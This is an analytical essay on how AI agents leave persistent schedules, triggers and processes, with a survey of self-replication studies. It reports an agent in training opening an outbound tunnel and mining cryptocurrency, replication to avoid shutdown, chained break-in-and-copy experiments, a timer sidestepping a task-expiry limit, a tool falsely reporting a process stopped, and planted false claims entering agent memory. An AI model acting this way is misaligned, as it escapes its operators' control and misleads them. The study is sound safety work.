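When the operator is present, Springdrift checks the agent's answers only against fixed rules and leaves the rest to the operator's judgement. In an autonomous run, a model also scores each answer, and the system tests it against a formal set of norms. Tool calls get the full check in both cases. Brady's evidence comes from one agent with one operator over 23 days, and he does not claim that the system is safe in general. His design does show that a harness can record whether a person or a timer started a run and adjust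 its safeguards accordingly.

### Triggers that outlast their purpose

In tests by Li and colleagues, a scheduled task survived when a Claude Code session was resumed, but it did not fire. Anthropic's documentation suggests a likely reason. Session tasks fire only while the program is running and idle, and a non-interactive run normally exits once it has its answer, leaving little or no idle time. The tests do not show whether the task would have fired in an ordinary interactive session, though the documentation indicates that it would.

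A schedule in a closed session is therefore stored data. It becomes a trigger again when somebody resumes the session, perhaps for an unrelated reason. If the administrator reopens last Tuesday's session to look up a command, its disk check becomes active again, unless the check was created more than seven days ago. The check does not make up for the runs it missed. Li and colleagues recommend that a harness ask the user again before it restores a schedule.

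Schedules on a server or in the cloud can run without anyone reopening a session. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the connection, but the job still runs every week with an expired key and posts to a channel that no one reads. The post argues that asking for an end date at the start would not help much, because most people would tell the agent to leave the task running. This is a guess about people's behaviour, but it is a reason to prefer a default expiry like Claude Code's, which doesn't depend on the user's answer.

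Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* summarises Arrakis Security's 2026 threat report. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. A job that runs once a quarter could easily fall into the 60-day group while working as intended, but it would not normally fall into the 180-day group, so the 44% figure is the better indication of neglect.

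About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook. If "dormant" refers to the 60-day group, that is roughly 19% of all enabled agents. In some cases, anyone who knew the web address could start the agent, which would run with all the access its stored credentials gave it. Across the whole sample, 22.9% of agents had at least one insecure trigger, including triggers that accepted the same request twice. By these numbers, an agent that nobody has used for months is about as easy for an outsider to start as any other. Nineteen percent of the agents had keys in their configuration that never expired.

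Arrakis, a vendor, drew this sample from its own customers and has a commercial interest in finding problems. Companies that hire a security firm to examine their agents may also differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have more agents or more reason to worry. The figures don't show that anyone misused these webhooks. An agent that has not run for 60 days may also have no trigger, since some agents start only when a person presses a button. But for the quarter with an open webhook, the webhook still works, and a stranger could send the next request. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said in Help Net Security that such agents remain because in most companies nobody owns them, so nobody removes anything when they fall out of use.

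## Processes that keep running after the task

The disk checker on the backup server doesn't need anything else to read it or listen for a trigger, but how the agent started it determines whether it is still running an hour after the agent's session ended.

### Parents, orphans and supervisors

On Linux and similar systems, almost every process has a parent, the process that started it. When an agent runs a command, the harness typically starts a shell, a program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts the program the command names. The disk checker is the shell's child and the harness's grandchild. It inherits the administrator's user account, so it can open any file the administrator can. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, inherit permissions in much the same way. In all 45 runs of tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the project's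 folder if and only if its parent could.

When a parent process exits, its children can keep running. The operating system re-parents them to another process, usually init, which starts at boot and runs until the machine shuts down. These orphaned processes keep their memory, open files and permissions. If the harness and the shell both exit, the disk checker keeps checking the disk, and only the parent ID shown for it in the process list changes.

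Some events end background programs. When a user closes a terminal window, the operating system sends a hang-up signal to the programs attached to it, and most of them exit. A program that the agent detached from the terminal doesn't get the signal. Some Linux installations kill a user's remaining processes at logout. When a container's first process exits, the operating system kills every other process in it. The same command can therefore start a process that runs for months on a server, or one that ends as soon as the harness closes its container.

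A supervisor is a program that starts other programs and restarts them when they stop. On most Linux machines this is systemd, which also serves as init. Kubernetes does the same job across a group of machines. Suppose the agent had registered the disk checker with systemd and set it to restart whenever it exits. If an administrator killed the checker, a new one would start moments later, with a different process number and none of the old one's working memory. To stop it permanently, the administrator would have to use systemd to stop the service and disable the entry that starts it at boot. That entry is a text file, so the checker persists because of stored data and a second process that reads it.

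Supervisors can stop restarting a program that keeps failing. By default, systemd stops after several failures within a few seconds. A program that crashes immediately may reach that limit, but one that runs properly for a minute before each crash can go on restarting indefinitely.

### When "stopped" does not mean stopped

To stop a background task, most users would ask the agent. Li and colleagues tested how well this works in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and each tool behaved the same way in all five of its runs.

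Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task and deleted it from its own list, but the process was still running, with init as its new parent. The task number in Claude Code refers to a wrapper around the program, so ending the wrapper can orphan the program inside. This false report is worse than an error message because a user who then asks Claude Code what is running will get a list without the process, and has to check the operating system's list to find it.

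Codex CLI stopped its task by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. This method targets the right program but isn't certain to end it, because programmers can make a program ignore Ctrl-C.

Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Its agent could still try the operating system's kill command through the shell, but the process IDs in Gemini CLI's list belong to wrapper shells. An agent that used them might end the wrapper and leave the program running, much as Claude Code did.

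Li and colleagues have told the vendors about these results and recommend a task number that covers a process and all its descendants. Linux can already group processes this way, and systemd uses the grouping to stop a service and its children together. The repair therefore looks like ordinary engineering work, and later versions may well include it.

### Running without initiating

The process list shows the name, owner, memory use and processor time of a process left running after the task. This information may not be enough for an administrator to tell what the process will do next.

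The process may be a *model loop*, which repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It may be a *fixed loop*, which runs the same code each time, like the disk checker or cron. Or it may be a *server*, which waits for requests and answers them. One example is the program that delivers the administrator's slow website. Another is a model server, which holds a model's weights in memory and returns text when another program sends a prompt.

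Initiation means starting an action without a new human request for it. Both kinds of loop do this. The disk checker starts a new check every minute without being asked each time, and a model loop can begin work that nobody thought of. A server waiting for requests is also a running process, but it doesn't initiate anything. If no requests arrive for a year, it does only its own housekeeping during that time.

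Running is therefore different from initiating action. A rule against leaving processes running would cover the website's server but not the cron entry, which has no process of its own until 02:00.

One program can also act as both a server and a loop. OpenClaw's gateway answers a user's messages and also starts a heartbeat every 30 minutes. Turning off the heartbeat would change what the gateway initiates, but the process list would look the same. A server that only waits for requests can still do harm. If it is a harness with shell access, one request, possibly from a stranger, can set off hundreds of commands.

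### The ROME incident

An agent called ROME started processes of its own during training, according to its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. ROME ran its commands in sandboxes on Alibaba Cloud servers.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs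 showed the agent making the tool calls that caused the traffic.

ROME opened a tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Because the connection was outbound, a firewall that filters only incoming connections would not have stopped whoever was at the other end from reaching the machine. The developers also observed the agent mining cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. None of the task prompts asked for a tunnel or mining, and the tasks required neither.

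*Let It Flow* explains the behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, but this is an inference from the observations. "Instrumental" normally describes a step towards some further goal, and the developers do not identify a goal that mining would have served. Training may have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or the model may have been reproducing commands from its training data, which included terminal sessions from developer forums. The match between timestamps and tool calls is good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, started the activity, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

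Once started, neither the tunnel nor the mining program would have needed the model. A mining program runs a fixed loop, while a tunnel is closer to a server and, once the connection is open, mostly passes along what arrives. But the developers' account of the incident gives no running times, so it doesn't establish that either process outlasted the episode in which the agent started it.

### When a copy counts as alive

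Tests of self-replication need a criterion for what makes a copy of an AI system more than a folder of files. Almost any agent can easily copy a folder, but a language model's weights and harness can sit on a disk for years without running.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai counted a trial as a success only if the copy was separate from the original, had the same functions and stayed alive afterwards. A live system meant two background processes, a model server that handles the "thinking" and an agent process that accepts tasks and acts on them. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and then did not intervene. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded in 9 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% Wilson intervals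 are wide, roughly 24–76% and 60–98%.

Much of the difficulty lay in getting the copy to run. Some Llama trials failed because the system didn't realise that it had to start a model server, or because it started a dummy server instead. In another failed trial, a system suspected that two programs were competing for the same network port and killed its own model server, which shut the system down.

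In the main experiments, the copy was a separate process on the same machine as the original, so it could keep running after the original stopped but not after a power cut. The researchers had earlier seen a copy start on a second machine, and moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

The researchers also tested whether a system could replicate to avoid shutdown. The system's goal of avoiding shutdown came from code they added, which would catch a termination signal and tell the AI system to copy itself before it was killed. The copy survived, with the same code in its start-up script. The paper names the signal as SIGKILL, which no Unix process can catch, so presumably the test used a different one.

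A larger study from the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), also required the copy to be running as a service that can handle instructions, since replication "is not a simple copy-and-paste". Of 32 systems, 11 replicated themselves at least once. The researchers mainly used models with downloadable weights, because a copy that relies on a company's remote model would stop working when the company turned the model off.

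Both Fudan studies checked that the copy was running, and the later one specifies that the model and agent processes must respond to queries. A copy that did nothing until somebody sent it a message would pass, so the test does not show whether a copy initiates anything. In one variant of the 2024 study, the copy did go on to replicate, but only after the original, at the researchers' request, instructed it to.

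The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, splits replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on a computer and persisting there, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark scores these as separate tasks and never joins them in one run, so it has no overall success criterion that could require a live copy. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measures how many of the component abilities a model has, but the model could still fail when it had to use them in sequence.

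*SOCK* (Raizada, 2025) defines self-replication as making a functioning, running copy that can also persist in different computing environments. It grades copying and persistence on separate scales. The models Raizada tested had considerable trouble with persistence, partly because they lost track of context.

Two further tests used Kubernetes, where starting more copies of a program is a normal response to heavy demand. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), the agent reaches the replication milestone when it has deployed a new, working replica on the cluster. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the task never asks for a copy, so the agent has to decide to make one itself, in response to something like a sustained high load. These tests come closer to measuring initiation. But an agent responsible for keeping a service available might be doing its job when it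 starts a second copy, and a human operator might well do the same.

### Chains of copies in 2026

The experiments of Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to the task. An agent first had to gain access to a deliberately vulnerable computer and then install a working model there. The researchers counted a success when the new model answered requests. They left refusals out of their success rates, which makes a large difference for some models:

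| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Responding copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |

The rate without refusals better measures what a model can do, because the rate in all runs also depends on how often the model refused under the researchers' mix of prompts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Under the Fudan definition, this would not be self-replication, since the copy lacks the functions of the system that made it.

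Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy running. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, gained full control of the target in 36% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but it never produced a copy that responded. A test that counted break-ins would have scored it well above zero.

Air and colleagues treat a chain, in which the copy attacks the next computer, as a stricter test. In most of their chain experiments, the researchers saved the contents of the compromised machine, loaded them as a new machine and started the next agent themselves, so the copy was stored data between steps. In a variant where the agents started one another, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a fully responding copy, as did 1 of 16 runs with a smaller Qwen model.

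The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and a chain of copies spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without further human input. Each new copy received the original prompt and began its own attack. The researchers stopped the experiment after three steps. The copies did initiate actions in this run, but they were carrying out an instruction a person had given at the start. This was a single demonstration, and every target had one easy weakness and no defences.

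These tests measure capability and provide little evidence about whether an agent would try to replicate without being instructed to. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking methods than about an AI system acting on its own.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on commercial internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the experiments tested whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves there and keep spreading without human help. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some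 security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the many steps involved, but they also struggled. The removed security steps make it hard to judge how soon this could happen on devices in people's homes.

### Immediacy, visibility and durability

A working copy of an AI system can act at once, but it is also far more conspicuous than the files it came from. The three grades differ in this way more generally:

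| Grade | Immediacy | Visibility | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | No effect until something reads it | Takes up disk space and may look like any other file | Survives a reboot and lasts until someone deletes it |
| Dormant trigger | Acts when its condition is met | Appears in a job table or settings page, if someone looks there | Survives a reboot if the entry is on disk and its listener starts again |
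| Running process | Can act at once | Appears in the process list and uses memory, and sometimes the processor and network | Normally ends at reboot unless a supervisor or start-up entry starts it again |

A running process can be more immediate than a dormant trigger and still act later. A process that sleeps for a month will act after a cron entry due in a minute, but the process already has its instructions in memory. So on Linux, deleting the disk checker's program file would not stop a checker that was already running.

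Some processes are much easier to notice than others. The disk checker might use a few megabytes of memory and go unnoticed for years. A large model needs specialised hardware. For example, Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model loop that sends its prompts to a company's servers can be as small as the disk checker, but the company receives every request and can cut off the loop's access.

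Occasional checks of the process list can miss a running process. Li and colleagues sampled the list repeatedly during their tests and still missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. None of the three coding agents had a tool that reports memory use, so a user would have to check through the operating system how much memory a leftover process was using. ROME's developers learned of its activity from network traffic. On a smart oven, there may be nobody who checks the processes or the network traffic.

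Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the size of AI models would expose any copying. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he points to the "noise" of sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine, and says the results might look much less frightening under even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI that can copy itself to thousands of computers.

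O'Reilly's argument is strong for a well-run company network but weaker for scattered machines with different owners, like the four in Palisade's chain, because no single administrator sees all the traffic. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without any suggestion from the researchers, instead of copying them from the first machine. A download of that size is still noticeable, but many people download models from Hugging Face for ordinary reasons.

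How long a process lasts depends on the machine it runs on. A laptop may restart every week, while a server can run for more than a year without a reboot, and a process on that server may last as long as a file during that time. The process is still more fragile than a file, because an error or a shortage of memory can end it at any time and erase whatever it held only in memory. A model loop can also keep running but lose the ability to choose actions, for example if its access key expires or its model server crashes.

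The order of clean-up matters when a supervisor manages the disk checker. If the administrator kills the process first, the supervisor starts another. Deleting the program file first leaves the current checker running until it exits or the machine restarts, after which the supervisor tries to start a file that no longer exists. The reliable order is to disable the supervisor's entry for the checker, stop the process and its children, confirm in the operating system's process list that they are gone, and then delete the files.

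## How one grade turns into another

Because a grade depends on the programs around an artefact, it can change while the artefact's contents stay the same. This could happen to the agent's cron entry by accident. After the administrator repairs the second disk, the nightly backup copies the entry onto it. The copy is stored data, because cron does not read that disk. If the main disk then fails and the administrator restores the server from the backup, the entry returns to cron's folder and fires at the next 02:00. This would happen even if the administrator had deleted the original entry, as long as the backup was made before the deletion.

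### Notes, triggers and processes

The note "check the disk again" has neither a condition nor a listener, but it can gain both later. Suppose that a month after the agent's session, the administrator installs OpenClaw on the server and adds a line to its heartbeat checklist telling the model to read the notes folder and deal with anything outstanding. A timer now starts a model run every 30 minutes, and the model reads the note. The timer supplies the condition, OpenClaw's gateway is the listener, and the note supplies the action. The trigger is the timer and the note together, since neither alone would cause a disk check.

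The note has not changed since the agent wrote it, so a search for recently modified files would miss it. It is a less dependable trigger than a cron entry, because the model may read it and do something else. If the administrator turns off the heartbeat, the note becomes stored data again.

A trigger becomes a process when it fires. At 02:00 cron creates a process for the disk check, but the entry stays in the table, so for a few seconds the server has both. Killing the process ends that check, but the next night's will still run. A one-time task in Claude Code, by contrast, deletes itself after running.

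When a running process stops, what it held in memory is normally lost, and only what it had written to disk remains as stored data. The amount saved varies. Suspending a whole virtual machine copies all of its memory to disk, while a coding agent's harness saves only the conversation.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a platform for building agents, describes an arrangement between these two. The platform ends an agent's process after it has been idle for about two minutes. The agent's saved state, database tables, schedules and checkpoints survive, but variables in memory, unfinished network requests and running timers are lost. An agent that goes idle with an hour left to wait will therefore wake on time only if itstored the wake-up time as a schedule rather than as a timer in memory.

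The model's unfinished reasoning also disappears when the agent hibernates. Suppose an agent starts a 20-minute software test and hibernates, intending to decide the next step when the result arrives. When it wakes, the model needs a record of what it was doing. Cloudflare suggests replaying the whole conversation, writing a short summary before hibernating, or keeping a structured plan with the current step marked. Its sample summary includes instructions for both outcomes. If the tests fail, for example, the model should notify the team and schedule another attempt in an hour. The summary is a note to a later run, much like "check the disk again", except that the developer has also arranged the event that will make the model read it.

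### The same work in different grades

The administrator could replace the disk-checking program with a cron job that runs the same check every minute. A dormant trigger would then monitor the disk almost as closely as the running process did.

A cron job is very similar to a process that waits between checks, because cron is itself a program that wakes every minute to look for work. Moving the check into cron's table leaves the waiting to cron, which was already running.

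Small differences remain between a program that sleeps between checks and a cron job that runs every minute. If a check takes two seconds and the program then sleeps for 60, it completes about 1,390 checks a day, while cron starts 1,440. The program can keep the last reading in memory, but the cron job has to write it to a file. If the disk stops responding, the program hangs on one check and makes no more, whereas cron keeps starting new jobs, so after an hour there could be 60 stuck processes. The program is always in the process list, but the cron job's process is there for only two seconds in every 60, so somebody who looked at the list once would probably miss it.

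Cloudflare's platform applies the same substitution to whole agents, which its documentation calls "durable identities, not always-on processes". A hibernating agent has no process. The platform starts one in response to a web request, a new connection from a user's browser, a call from another program, a scheduled alarm or an email, then loads the agent's saved state and passes on the event. A user who writes to the agent once a day could not tell it from a program that had been running all along.

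By the definitions used here, a hibernating agent is a dormant trigger with the platform as its listener. In Cloudflare's illustration, 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time amount to about 100 running at any moment. A count of processes would miss the other 9,900. (The illustration is part of a sales argument about the cost of idle servers, but the arithmetic holds for any system that works this way.)

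Even repeated checking needs no continuous process. In one of the documentation's examples, an agent waits for a video service that cannot notify it when a video is ready. The agent stores a schedule for a check 60 seconds later and can then hibernate. If the video is unfinished, the agent schedules another check, and the waits grow to a maximum of ten minutes. The agent needs no recurring schedule because each run creates the trigger for the next. The sample code does not limit the number of attempts, so a video job that neither succeeded nor failed would keep the agent checking indefinitely.

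Hive, a system for running several coding agents at once, moved the schedule from the agents to the operating system. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) explains why. Anderson, who works at IBM Research, had been maintaining an open-source project with agents that were meant to work around the clock, using the loops built into their harnesses. The loops would stop without warning. Sessions paused at night to ask for permission or ended when they hit a usage limit, and nothing restarted them. In the morning he would find that all the agents had been idle for hours.

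In Hive's production setup, an agent starts, reads a policy file and then waits at its prompt. A systemd timer starts a program called the governor, which counts the waiting work every five minutes and decides which agents are due. A supervisor then types a work order into the agent's terminal, as a person would. The agent that scans for new problems gets an order every 10 minutes when more than 20 items are waiting, and every half hour when there are two or fewer. Another timer triggers a check every 20 minutes that kills stalled agents and starts replacements.

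The agent does the same work as before, but it no longer has a schedule. Instead, a timer elsewhere on the machine prompts it. An inspector who examined only the agent's session would find a process waiting for input and might conclude that it acts when a person asks it to.

Hive's agents also depend very little on any particular process. They reread the policy file at every work order, so a person can change what they do by editing that file, without restarting anything. A shared ledger records which agent has claimed which task and how far the task has progressed. If a session crashes, a new one reads the ledger and carries on, even if it runs on a different company's model.

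One of Hive's timers restarts every agent session after six days because Claude Code's recurring tasks expire after seven. Anthropic introduced that limit to end forgotten loops. Anderson had not forgotten his loops and wanted only to keep them running reliably. But the limit applies only to tasks inside a session, so an outside timer that keeps starting new sessions defeats it.

Anderson, who developed Hive, reports that the new design ended the silent failures. His results cover Hive's first week, in which it closed at least 36 issues across six code repositories. They show that the arrangement can work, but a week is too short to learn much about how often it fails.

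### How long before each artefact can act

The three artefacts on the backup server can be ranked by the longest possible wait between the end of the agent's session and each one's first action. If something happens once every T minutes, the longest wait is T minutes and the average is T/2, assuming the session is equally likely to end at any point in the cycle.

| Artefact | Longest wait | Longest wait after someone adds a 30-minute heartbeat that reads the notes |
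|---|---|---|
| Disk-checking program | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Nightly cron job | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Notes file | No limit | 30 minutes |

Without the heartbeat, the order follows the grades. The process takes effect first, then the nightly job, and the unread note may never take effect. With the heartbeat, the note moves ahead of the nightly job, although nobody has edited either. The job would still come first if the session ended just before 02:00, but the chance of that is only about 1% for a session that ends at a random time.

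The 30 minutes is the longest wait until the model reads the note, and the model may then ignore it. Let p be the chance that any one heartbeat leads to a disk check. If each heartbeat is independent of the others, the average wait in minutes is

30 × (1/p − 1/2).

When p is 1, the note's average wait is 15 minutes. It reaches 12 hours, the average wait for the nightly job, when p is about 4%. So the note would take effect sooner than the job on average even if the model ignored it 23 times out of 24.

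The heartbeats are probably less independent than the calculation assumes, because they use the same model, the same checklist and nearly the same input. A model that dismisses the note once may dismiss it every time, and then there is again no limit on the wait. The calculation still shows that a grade assigned to the note when the agent wrote it would poorly predict what happens after the administrator installs a heartbeat.

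### From a background run to a later answer

A heartbeat can pick up text from outside the user's machine, and that text need not contain an instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false claims that OpenClaw agents read on a social network during background runs. The highest rates at which the claims misled agents or entered their memory come from quite different conditions.

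Five agents had the same tools and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and differed only in persona: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. Of the nine false claims, three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two fictional financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. An agent counted as misled if it acted on the claim without pointing out the problem. Another copy of Haiku judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

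In the same-session test, the user asked the question immediately after the background run. The bold agent had the highest rate of being misled, 61%, when the post came from a moderator and every comment agreed with it. The skeptical agent was misled in 17% of its runs, and the average across all five agents was 47%. Access to web search lowered the average only to 44%. The agents could decide whether to search, and some did not, while others searched and still trusted the post.

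For the later-session test, each agent read a post during a heartbeat and did some unrelated tasks. The user then asked it, more or less firmly, to save what it had learned. A new session followed, with a question that did not mention the social network. The researchers ran this once with the agent sent directly to the false post and once with the post among 19 harmless ones. These are the results without web search:

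| The user's request to save | Claim saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Claim saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| A polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| A direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| An instruction to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

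Each percentage is based on 45 runs, nine claims for each of five agents, so small differences mean little. The dip at "a direct instruction" in the mixed feed is a difference of two runs. The 18% in the bottom row is 8 of 45 runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

Mixing the false post with harmless ones mainly made the agents less likely to save it. With the strongest request, the share of runs in which they saved the claim fell from 91% to 29%. A saved claim still often misled the agent later, in 34 of 41 cases without the harmless posts and 8 of 13 with them. Web search helped more in the new session than in the old one, cutting the share of all runs in which the claim misled the agent from 76% to 42%. It helped most with the financial questions and least with the software ones.

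No agent saved a claim unless the user asked it to save something (0 of 45), though this result is compatible with a true rate of unprompted saving of up to about 8%. In these experiments, a person therefore helped turn background reading into stored data, without knowing what the agent had read. But depending on its settings, OpenClaw can have a model choose material to save before shortening a long conversation, so a session that ran for days might store the claim without any request.

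All the agents used one small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, so the rates may not apply to current systems. But the route depends on the shared session, which the later fix left in place. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving heartbeats a separate context and recording where each memory came from, but they tested neither measure. OpenClaw already had part of the first one. Shapira and colleagues write that its cron jobs can run in isolated sessions, while heartbeats run in the main one. If a user moved the background reading to an isolated cron job, it would stay out of the conversation, and a later request to save the day's lessons would not include it.

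### What virus theory says about inspecting artefacts

Cohen (1987) faced a similar difficulty in deciding what makes a piece of text dangerous. In *Computer Viruses*, he defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He pointed out that computers have no fundamental distinction between data and programs, and wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". For example, an interpreter takes text that someone typed into an editor and runs it.

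His later formal definition, which the computer scientist Spinellis summarises, counts a string as a virus only with respect to a particular machine. The machine is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A viral set is a pair (M, V), where M is a machine and V is a set of strings. Whenever M processes a string from V, it must later write a string from V elsewhere on the tape.

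Cohen proved that any finite string is a virus for some machine. For example, if a machine were built to copy whatever it finds, any text it found would be a virus there, even "check the disk again". No string is a virus on a machine that never writes anything. Cohen's definition also covers useful programs, such as a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself.

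An artefact's grade similarly depends on both the artefact and the programs that will read it. Cohen's theorem does not carry over directly, because it concerns copying and the grades concern how an action starts. But an inspector still cannot tell from the notes file alone whether it is stored data or part of a trigger.

Even when the machine is known, no detector can correctly determine for every program file whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector, D, existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on itself. If D classifies it as a virus, the program does nothing further. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects another program. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The program can be given the access to its own text that this requires, since, as Marion notes, a theorem by the logician Kleene provides one way to construct self-replicating programs.

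The same construction shows that no general procedure can sort all possible programs into those that will initiate actions and those that will not. If a detector could tell whether any program will ever start another job by itself, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts.

This result rules out a detector that is right about every program, but any particular virus can still be caught. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) compared the contest to a cowboy proverb that every horse can be ridden and every rider can be thrown. His sample virus marked infected files with the line 1234567, so a few lines of code could refuse any file that began with it. An attacker who knew about the check could change the number.

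Practical scanners avoid the problem by looking only for known viruses on a known kind of machine. Spinellis proved that even then, identifying a virus that keeps rewriting itself without error is NP-complete if the virus has a fixed maximum length, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But he showed that for his own example, a scanner that tolerates some false alarms needs only time proportional to the length of the file.

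An even easier question for an inspector on the backup server is which programs there will read a given file automatically. Cron reads its job tables, systemd reads its service entries, the harness reads its memory files and settings, and OpenClaw reads its heartbeat checklist. The inspector can list these places and check whether each artefact is in one of them, without predicting what any program will do. The notes file is not on the list until the administrator adds the notes folder to the checklist. The inspector therefore has to repeat the check whenever someone installs or reconfigures a listener, even if none of the agent's files has changed.

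Such a list can be incomplete. OpenAI's agents read messages in a package registry that nobody had set up as a message board, and an inspector probably wouldn't have listed the agents as its readers. The listener may also be on another company's servers, as with a GitHub webhook.

Even a complete list would show only that a program will read the text, and what happens next depends on what that program can do. Cohen gave the example of a system that can only display files, and so cannot modify anything, whatever the files contain. A heartbeat agent that could only send its user a message would be nearly as limited. It might pass on a false claim or an outdated reminder, but no note could make it delete a backup. An agent with shell access could do almost anything the administrator's account can do, so the inspector must again predict the behaviour of a general-purpose program.

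Cohen also considered keeping a list, for every file, of all the users who had influenced it. A program's output would inherit the lists of all its inputs. For an agent's memory, this would preserve the information that a claim came from a social network. But everything in a model's input may influence its output, so after one heartbeat on a public website, every note the agent wrote in that session would carry the website's name. Cohen expected any cautious marking scheme to have this problem. Because exact tracing is impractical, the marks spread to harmless files, and users gradually lose the ability to share them.

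## What counts as acting without a new human request

The proposed line would forbid any artefact that can start an action without a new human request for it. This is harder to apply than it looked on the backup server, where the line would forbid the cron entry and the disk checker but allow the notes file. Once the administrator installs a heartbeat, the line would forbid the notes file too. Other cases depend on what the line's words mean, especially "can", "start", "new", "human" and "request".

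### Capacity and use

The word "can" makes the line a rule about capacity, so it applies to the cron entry as soon as cron loads it, even though at noon the entry has not yet started anything. A rule about use would not apply until 02:00. A rule about capacity suits a ban whose purpose is to prevent harm.

It is harder to decide how much of a machine's configuration to treat as fixed when judging what it can do. With its heartbeat turned off, OpenClaw's gateway starts nothing by itself, but changing one setting would turn the heartbeat back on. A new Linux server with cron could run any job somebody writes for it. If "can" includes everything a machine could do after somebody reconfigures it, the ban covers nearly every computer.

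Under a more workable definition, an artefact can start an action if it would eventually do so with the present programs and settings, even if no person did anything more. The cron entry and the disk checker pass this test. The notes file fails until a heartbeat reads the folder. The website's server also fails, at least if all its visitors are people. A start-up entry passes only if the machine sometimes restarts by itself, for example after an automatic update.

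### Electronic agents in commercial law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model for state legislatures. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly without an individual's review or action. Congress put almost the same definition into the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the uniform act, and both acts are part of the legal framework for deals that AI agents make today.

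The drafters wanted to keep contracts valid. A contract normally requires both sides to intend it, but when a bookseller's website accepts an order at midnight, nobody at the bookseller intends anything about that order. According to the comments on the uniform act, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The comments treat the electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The E-SIGN Act has a matching rule in the chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. An electronic agent's involvement does not by itself invalidate a contract, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract binds.

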